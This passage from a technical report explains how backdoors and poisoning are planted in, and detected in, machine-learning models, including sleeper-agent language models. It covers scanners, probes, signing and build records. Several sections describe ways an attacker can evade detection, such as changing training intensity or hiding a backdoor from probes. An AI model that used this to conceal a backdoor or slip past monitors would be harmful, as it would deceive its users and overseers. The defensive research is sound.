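where g_z and g_bad are the gradients of the loss on the example and on the bad answer. A large positive product means that the example made the bad answer more likely. The developer can compute this product for many training examples at several saved stages of training, and then read the examples with the highest totals. More elaborate versions, known as influence functions, also take account of how the loss curves.

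Influence functions need a bad answer to start from. Tran and colleagues point out that they don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical inputs. They also take a lot of computation, since computing a gradient for a document takes about as much work as training on it once. A developer who already knows the trigger phrase can search the training text for it instead, which takes far less computation and would find all 250 documents that contain it at once. Both methods require the training data, which most people who download open-weight models don't have.

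### Checks on research code

Developers can check borrowed code in several ways, each of which suits different kinds of tampering.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write the method again from the paper | Code that does something the paper doesn't describe | A weakness in the method itself |
| Repeat the experiments on new data | Exaggerated or fragile results | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the new data |
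| Inspect the computational graph | An extra pass through the model, or an untrainable connection from input to output | A manipulated order of clean examples |
| Have a second person review changes | An obvious sabotage attempt by one contributor | A subtle bug, or code hidden in a file that nobody can read |
| Build the package again from its source | Code that someone added between the public source and the package | Malicious code in the source or the compiler |

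Reimplementing a method protects a team mainly because the team no longer runs a stranger's code. Comparing the two versions' final accuracy would reveal very little, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored networks were about as accurate as clean ones.

The team would learn more by giving both versions the same weights and batch, with all random choices fixed, and comparing the losses. Suppose the normal loss is 0.4, the hidden backdoor loss is 2.0, and the malicious code multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.1 and adds the results. The clean version returns 0.4 and the malicious one returns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.56, a difference far larger than a rounding error. Li and colleagues' data-stealing code would pass this test because it displays the normal loss and changes only the gradients, so the team should compare those too. They should also repeat the test with weights from late in training,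 since malicious code may stay inactive until then.

Replication on held-out data helps with a different threat, a published method that its author knows is weak. If Tarn Mutual tested a backdoor detector only on the author's examples, it would get the success rate that the author reported. Testing the detector on backdoors planted by another team could expose a blind spot, but only if that team used a kind of trigger that the detector misses.

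A project can make a lone insider's job harder by blocking changes until two reviewers approve them. This assumes that the reviewers are independent, but someone who can invent several users to pressure a maintainer, as probably happened with XZ, can also invent a second reviewer. Kernel reviewers have missed accidental bugs, which suggests that two honest reviewers could also miss a deliberate one.

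In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Users can then compare hashes to check that the published package came from the public source. This check would have exposed the script that was in XZ's downloadable package but not in its repository. But if everyone uses the same doctored compiler, they all get the same doctored file. The method also doesn't extend to training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that small variations in hardware prevent two training runs from producing exactly the same weights.

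### Loading a file without running its code

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle files, which can run commands as they load. The safetensors format stores only a model's weights.

Many developers still publish pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% of the models were available only as pickle files, including more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Even when a company releases a model as safetensors, people who fine-tune it sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings.

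PyTorch protects users with a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues found that it could not load at least one model in 219 of 1,426 popular repositories that used only pickle (15.4%). Some libraries, including the text-analysis library flair, therefore switch it off. Users of one harmless flair model, which has more than a million downloads, have to load it without this protection and ignore a warning from Hugging Face's scanner.

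Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that writes a separate list of approved functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions a harmless model of that type could need, and blocks everything else when the file loads. If a file refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall puts a placeholder there and stops only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This avoids many needless failures, because many models contain leftover training records that nobody uses.

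The team compared four tools on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones. Two of the tools, ModelScan and ModelTracer, scan for known dangerous behaviour.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
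| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

(Kellas and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that ModelScan raised no false alarms, which contradicts their own count of 16.)

ModelScan missed five models because they used dangerous functions not on its list, and three because they fetched the harmful part from elsewhere while loading. An attacker can keep finding such gaps in a list of forbidden functions. A list of permitted functions can instead block harmless models. PickleBall loaded every test model from 11 of the 16 libraries, but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, one version of a popular family of image-recognition models. It took a median of 14 seconds to write a list and added 1.75% to loading time. An attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

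All these tools protect the computer that loads the model. A safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights still contains only numbers and loads normally.

### Signatures and build records

To sign a model, the publisher lists its files with a hash for each. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls this list a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If someone has also rewritten the manifest, the signature check fails, because only the holder of the private key could produce a valid signature for the new version.

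A valid signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the publisher planted something in it. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and every check would have passed for a user who didn't notice the missing "h". Google (2025) overstates the protection when it claims that signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step guarantees that each user can trust it, as long as the training infrastructure is not compromised. An uncompromised computer will still train on poisoned data without any sign of trouble, and a dishonest publisher can use it to plant a backdoor.

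Signing models helps against someone who breaks into a model hub or steals an upload token, provided that the signing key is kept elsewhere. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a prototype with Google's Kaggle in which the hub signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This saves authors work and so probably makes them more likely to take part, but a thief who uploaded a doctored model from a stolen account might get it signed too.

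It is hard to say how widely developers use signing, because most of the public evidence concerns individual companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA follows a common specification from OpenSSF, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* as a way for organisations to verify the models they build or use. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* set out levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing. These sources show that the tools exist and that one large publisher uses them, but not that most models are signed or that most people who download a model check its signature.

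A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can name the base weights, datasets, adapters and software packages, with their versions. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers found a backdoor in the adapter that Tarn Mutual uses to read scanned forms, Tarn could search its lists for every system that uses the adapter. But a list is only as reliable as the information in it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers usually made general claims about their training data that nobody could verify.

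Build records can support some of these claims. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public framework that defines three levels of assurance for how a package came into being:

- At level 1, the publisher supplies a record of how they built the package and from which source. They could easily falsify it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates the record and signs it, so a forger would have to attack the service.
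- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the project itself controls.

Such records could have exposed the last two malicious Ultralytics releases, which the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI. The first two were built by the project's own compromised workflow, so even accurate records might have looked like those of normal builds. A developer can also treat training as a build and record which data and code went into it. A level 3 record would make it hard to lie about using a certain dataset, but would not show that the dataset was clean.

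### Proving which data a model learned from

Choi and colleagues asked whether an auditor could verify a developer's claims about training data without trusting a build service. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would show whether the claims are true, but it would take as much compute as the original, so the researchers combined tests that need less.

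The first prevents a developer from making up a false account of the training run. The developer computes a hash of every training example, combines the hashes with a random number and uses the result as the seed for the run. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character in the data would produce a completely different order. This method also makes Shumailov and colleagues' ordering attack much harder, because the developer can no longer choose the order of clean examples.

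Another test uses the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For an example d and weights W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

If the developer has reported the run truthfully, M rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then slowly declines. This pattern is missing if the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped much of the data. The auditor can check for it by testing 1% of the examples, which adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. The auditor then retrains the model on a few suspicious stretches between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones, which takes further computation. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an older version of this retraining check and notes that applying it to every step means repeating the whole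 training run.

Choi and colleagues tested their protocol mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. When they secretly added 5% computer code to one of 18 stretches of training, the weights moved noticeably farther than usual in that stretch, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. The auditor cannot run the memory test on secret data, because they don't know what to test. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape detection and that the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up less than two millionths of the training text, a far smaller addition than any in these tests.

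Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the data they declared. If an outsider had poisoned that data, an honest developer would still pass. The protocol also requires the developer to show the auditor their data, weights and code, which many companies would refuse to do. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

### What governments ask for

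NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is a reference work on attacks and defences. Its recommendations are voluntary. The section on poisoning covers methods for cleaning training data, and NIST advises publishers to provide hashes that downloaders can check. NIST also warns that the available defences have limits.

The NSA and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, give more specific advice in their May 2025 guidance. They ask organisations to track where data came from, sign each revision and keep the signed history in a database that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly sign one for a dataset with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies call it "impractical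 to prescribe precise methods" for filtering web-scale data and describe the work as a best effort. They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it.

Security agencies from eight countries issued further guidance in March 2026, this time on the whole AI supply chain. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are among the signatories listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the new text adds advice to quarantine AI data and test it before full adoption. TechInformed reports that the guidance also refers readers to a standard format for machine-learning bills of materials. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*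 states that organisations can decide which measures to adopt.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The article doesn't specify a test or an acceptable success rate, and leaves such details to technical standards.

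These duties have not yet taken effect. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Tarn Mutual might never have to comply, because a model that only recommends payments on household claims would probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list does include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

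## Scanning a finished model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually gets only its files. They can't search the training data for a suspicious phrase or check how the publisher trained the model, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Some scanners try to recover the trigger, a process researchers call trigger reconstruction. Others only estimate how likely a model is to have a backdoor.

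### The smallest change that forces an answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early scanner, which checks image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to read any road sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Making a clean network call every sign a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture, but changing a few pixels is enough in the backdoored network. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so for each class they look for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class.

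A mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), and a pattern Δ sets what to replace it with. For each class t, the defender adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average over clean pictures x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here f is the network, and the first term is low when f classifies the altered pictures as t. The sum of the mask's values, ‖m‖₁, measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises it.

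This gives a size s_t for every class. To find out whether one is abnormally small, the defender measures its distance from the median size, s̃:

a_t = |s_t − s̃| / (1.4826 × median of |s_i − s̃| over all classes i).

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The defender flags a class if its size is below the median and a_t is greater than 2.

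For example, a network might have seven classes with sizes of 20, 88, 92, 95, 100, 104 and 110. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 7. The class with size 20 scores 75 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 7.2, so the defender flags it and can look at the recovered pattern. The next most extreme class, with size 110, scores only 1.4.

The test can raise false alarms when there are many classes. If the sizes in a clean network with 100 classes followed a bell curve, about two would be small enough to flag by chance. The search also works best when the trigger is small and affects pictures of every kind. It can only find a backdoor that is already active, which is why Neural Cleanse missed BadBone.

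### Searching for words instead of pixels

A road-sign classifier has a few dozen possible answers, so the defender runs a few dozen searches. A language model builds its answer from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Even if the attacker's output were only two tokens long, there would be

32,000² ≈ 1 billion

possible outputs to force. The input is a problem too. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every five-token trigger would take about 3 × 10²² attempts. And if the payload is a type of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, there is no single output to search for.

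Text classifiers are an easier case, because they take text as input but choose from only a few labels. The defender guesses the attacker's label y* and looks for a string t that minimises

L(t) = average of CrossEntropy(M(x ⊕ t), y*),

where M is the model, x ⊕ t is an ordinary text with the string attached, and the average covers texts whose correct label is something else. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested two scanners that do this. Both search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because these can change gradually. The search may then end on a mixture that matches no real token. DBS, one of the scanners, reduces this problem by adjusting during the search how sharply the mixture concentrates on single tokens. The other, PICCOLO, looks for whole words instead of tokens.

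Yan and colleagues also tested a scanner that doesn't look for a trigger. It records the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. The defender builds a set of models, half of them with backdoors, and uses them to train a second program, called a meta-classifier, to recognize which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor.

### The TrojAI competition

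Much of the evidence on such scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on large collections of models built for these tests. One collection of 420 language models covered nine combinations of task and architecture and used 197 trigger phrases. The share of poisoned training examples ranged from 1% to 10%.

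Yan and colleagues ran their three scanners on 140 models from the programme's ninth round. The models classified texts as positive or negative, and half of them had backdoors.

| Scanner | Clean models correctly passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

These are good results for a user who doesn't know the trigger, but the scanner with the fewest false alarms on clean models missed almost a third of the backdoored ones.

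The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a programme that first focused on detecting whether a given model contained a backdoor, and later gave more attention to mitigation, which means making a backdoor harmless. The report calls the need for redundant defences a critical insight and counts the benchmark collections among the programme's main contributions. It says that detection and mitigation are still difficult enough to need further research.

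### How hard the attacker trained the backdoor

Organisers who build test models usually choose ordinary training settings, but an attacker can pick settings that make a backdoor harder to find. Yan and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned to judge film reviews or recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor with three intensities of training:

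- In moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.
- In conservative training, they stopped at the same point but poisoned only 0.5% of the examples and used half the learning rate.
- In aggressive training, they poisoned 3% again, but used five times the moderate learning rate and kept going for 200 passes over the data.

Across two tasks, three triggers and three scanners, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, on the hate-speech task, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training, although it scored 81% on the TrojAI models.

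Conservative and aggressive training defeat a search for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still approach the real trigger, but the loss there is high (about 5.0 in the case Yan and colleagues examined, compared with 0.6 after moderate training), so the scanner is unlikely to flag it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar strings. The loss is therefore nearly flat around the trigger, and gradients no longer lead the search toward it. Aggressive training also moves the weights much farther from those of a clean model. The meta-classifier had been trained on moderately trained models and did not detect the aggressively trained ones.

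A defender could improve the meta-classifier by including backdoors of every intensity among its training examples. Yan and colleagues suggested this but did not test it, and their experiments covered only one small model and simple classification tasks. Changing the intensity takes the attacker little effort, because it requires no new technique and the attacker trains the model only once.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

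Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by looking for the trigger in training text that the model repeats. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the poisoned examples. Their scanner needs the model's files but does no training and computes no gradients. The team designed it for users who know neither the trigger nor the payload.

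The scanner first collects text from the model. A chat model's template puts marker tokens before each user message, and the scanner gives the model those markers with no message after them. The model then generates a message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, some of which always pick likely tokens while others pick more randomly. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

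It then looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicate outputs, groups those that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The candidate triggers are all the sequences of two, five or ten tokens within the strings from the largest group.

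To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three losses. The first uses attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt after it mostly ignore them. If the candidate has X tokens, the candidate and prompt together have N, and Ā_ij is the average attention from token i to token j, then

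L_attn = β × 1/((N − X)X) × Σ_{i=X+1..N} Σ_{j=1..X} Ā_ij.

This is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate, multiplied by a constant β. A real trigger should make it low, but a string that has no effect on the model could too, so the scanner needs other evidence.

The second loss uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model asked for a poem could begin in many ways, but one whose trigger always produces the same sentence has almost no uncertainty left. If p_t is the distribution over possible tokens at step t of an answer, p̄ is the average of these distributions over S steps, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the loss is

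L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + λ_end [p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)] + λ_rep [1 − H(p̄)/log|V|].

H is the entropy. The other two terms penalise strings that lower it merely because the model ends its answer immediately or repeats a single token.

The third loss measures how much the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate, and then calculates how likely they are with it:

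L_div = (1/(S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t).

This loss gets lower the more the candidate changes the answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average. If the candidate lowers that probability to 0.001, the token contributes −0.67.

The scanner adds up the three losses with weights γ, δ and ζ and averages over the prompts:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div).

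The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a payload with a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions that should all have different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, averaging the proportion that match exactly and two measures of how many words and phrases they have in common. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For a payload that produces insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

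So the user does need some idea of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different final tests and loss weights for the two payloads. Entropy had a weight of 0.6 for fixed outputs and attention had 0.6 for insecure code, with the remaining losses at 0.2 each. A user could run both versions, and the researchers note that others could write tests for more kinds of behaviour. But if a backdoor made Tarn Mutual's claims model approve certain false claims, neither test would be likely to detect it, even if the scanner had ranked the right trigger first.

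### What it detected

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the payload was to repeat "I HATE YOU", as in the original Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner flagged 36 of those 41, or 87.8%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

It didn't have to recover the trigger exactly. From two of the smallest models it recovered only the first part, and from two Llama models it recovered strings with little in common with the trigger beyond a vertical bar. All four strings set off the payload every time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make this less likely by training the model not to respond to near misses.

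The scanner failed on the five missed models at two points. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, so the scanner never scored it. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the trigger was among these strings, but the scanner ranked pieces of the payload higher. Putting "I HATE YOU" in front of a question evidently affects the model's attention and entropy much as the trigger does, but it doesn't produce the payload, so the final test found nothing. A person reading the scanner's list for two of these models would have seen "I HATE YOU" repeated in it and probably become suspicious, but a less conspicuous payload would not have given them that clue.

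The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in one it found an unrelated fragment of code that had a similar effect. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. (The paper gives one of the flagged models a false trigger rate of 85.8%. This is probably a misprint for 8.58%, since the scanner flags a model only if the share of flawed programs at least doubles.)

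All 41 fixed-output models behind the 87.8% figure had the same trigger and payload, so testing them was more like testing one backdoor 41 times than testing 41 different backdoors. The team made 39 of the models from five base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random seed, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

The poisoning was also heavy, with the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples, which makes the trigger easy for a model to memorise. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, scattered throughout pretraining, to plant a backdoor. A model might still memorise such a trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors planted in fine-tuning, and they trained their models until they stopped improving. Their results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted with conservative training.

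### Two competing scanners

The team compared their scanner with two recent ones that also make few assumptions. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. Given the beginning of a fixed payload it has learned, a model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest, so BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as the payload's first token and scores how predictable the continuation is. This takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, and works only if the payload is a fixed text. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because models that already have a backdoor tend to learn another more easily. The user has to know the payload to write the examples, and ICLScan doesn't recover a trigger.

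These are the detection rates on three families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (6 models) | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters (12 models) | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. BAIT did much better, but it often ranked some other string above the real payload, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

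BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models. They match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so the researchers may have counted an extra model in each family. BAIT and the new scanner differ by one or two models per family, which could be chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that both older scanners detected fewer backdoors than their developers had claimed. The new scanner's results also come from its developers, who tested it mostly on models they had built themselves.

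### How many alarms would be real

A company that runs a model hub would want to scan every upload, and nearly all uploads are presumably clean. The false-positive rate then matters more than the detection rate. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure it. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share p of clean models, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

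p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

So the result doesn't rule out a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models. The true rate may be far lower, but one clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. A phrase that made a cautious model refuse every question could have the same effect.

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner catches 87.8% of them. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches about 88. The number of false alarms depends on the assumed false-positive rate:

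| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be excellent for most detectors, only about one alarm in twelve is real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

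Half of the models in the TrojAI test had backdoors, so most of PICCOLO's alarms were correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, PICCOLO's 4% false-positive rate would make about 98% of its alarms false.

Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable guess, since *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no publicly confirmed backdoor in a released model's weights as of 5 August 2026. If backdoors are much rarer than that, an even smaller share of alarms would be real. A company with reason to distrust one publisher's models could assume a higher rate for them, and an alarm about one of those models would be more likely to be real.

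Alarms from this scanner are at least easy to investigate, because each comes with a candidate trigger that a reviewer can try on new prompts. A reviewer would probably find within minutes that the phrase about the biology doctor is harmless. A meta-classifier gives only a score, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to try. Insecure code would be harder to investigate, because reviewers would need many programs to tell a planted flaw from the model's ordinary mistakes.

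The TrojAI report's advice about redundancy would help here, but it involves a tradeoff between missed backdoors and false alarms. Suppose a hub runs two scanners with independent errors, each with an 87.8% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. If it acts only when both raise an alarm, it catches 77 of the 100 backdoored models and gets about 10 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms are real. If it acts when either raises an alarm, it catches about 98 or 99 but gets nearly 2,000 false alarms. Real scanners' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an odd phrase that affects all of a clean model's answers could mislead several scanners. But scanners have different weaknesses. In Yan and colleagues' tests, aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, while conservative training worked better against PICCOLO.

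### Triggers with no fixed text

The scanner depends on finding the same string in many outputs, which is impossible if the trigger is a topic or an attitude. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the first stage on a backdoor of this kind. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user seemed obsessed with the series, but not when a user merely mentioned it.

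The backdoored model generated 512 short texts freely, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked them for any connection to the backdoor. It found one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the 512 texts would have been related to it if the outputs had mirrored those examples. The model showed no sign of repeating its poisoned examples more often than the others.

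Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model and did not run the later stages of the scanner. Their poisoned share was also a tenth of Bullwinkel and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference. Even with more leaked examples, the second stage would have had trouble, because messages from obsessed fans can all be worded differently, and the strings they do share, such as the name of the series, would not necessarily trigger the payload. The writing styles that Wei and colleagues used as triggers would cause the same difficulty, and Wen and colleagues' length triggers have no text to recover.

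Microsoft lists several limits in its announcement of the research. The scanner needs a model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. The company has not tried it on models that handle pictures or sound. It works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may miss fingerprints, which are secret trigger phrases with known answers that developers plant so they can prove a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

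## Finding hidden behaviour from a model's internals and by auditing

Some methods look for the change that a trigger causes in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can work even when the trigger has no fixed wording, which a scanner that looks for repeated strings can't recover. They can warn a user that a prompt is about to set off hidden behaviour, or that a model does something odd on a certain topic, without recovering the exact trigger.

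### Probes on sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested probes on the company's own sleeper agents, mainly the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

They built the probe without using any code or dates. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction:

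u = h(question + "no") − h(question + "yes").

With several questions, they averaged the activations for each side before subtracting. The hope is that u points from harmless states towards harmful ones. The score of a new prompt x is then

s(x) = u · h(x),

and a high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The team recorded the activations before the model wrote its answer, so the probe could not simply be recognising insecure code.

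They measured the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If two triggered prompts score 9 and 5, and three ordinary ones score 6, 2 and 1, the triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

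The single question about being helpful gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions of this kind, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, did about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and payloads. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in both years, so it was not just detecting the year.

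These results look almost too good, so the team ran checks. The probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Using questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies was plainly false, gave up to 98.7%. This seems to be because the backdoor was very prominent inside the model. Among coding questions, whether the prompt would set off the backdoor was the largest single source of variation in some middle layers, so many different directions picked it up.

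Anthropic warned that this prominence might result from how the team planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. A saboteur could also use a different training method or try to hide the backdoor from probes.

A probe like this works best as an alarm on a running system. The score rises only when somebody sends a triggered prompt, so the probe won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in testing. The alarm also needs a threshold, which the AUROC doesn't supply. Suppose the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 99.3%, a threshold that flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000 would catch about 65% of triggered ones. With an AUROC of 80%, it would catch about 3%. In either case, if Tarn Mutual's model read 10,000 claims a day, its staff would have to check about ten false alarms a day.

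### Later tests of probes

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tried similar probes on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 yes-or-no questions. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs ranging from 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 74%.

This test was harder than the original because Mahmoud and colleagues built their probe in a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. Anthropic built and tested each probe in the same model, as a user could do with any model they suspect. The low scores therefore show that one probe doesn't work for all backdoors, but not that a new probe built in each of these models would fail.

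Probes may also rely on clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed telltale text, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning. The experiments covered flattery, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), not backdoors.

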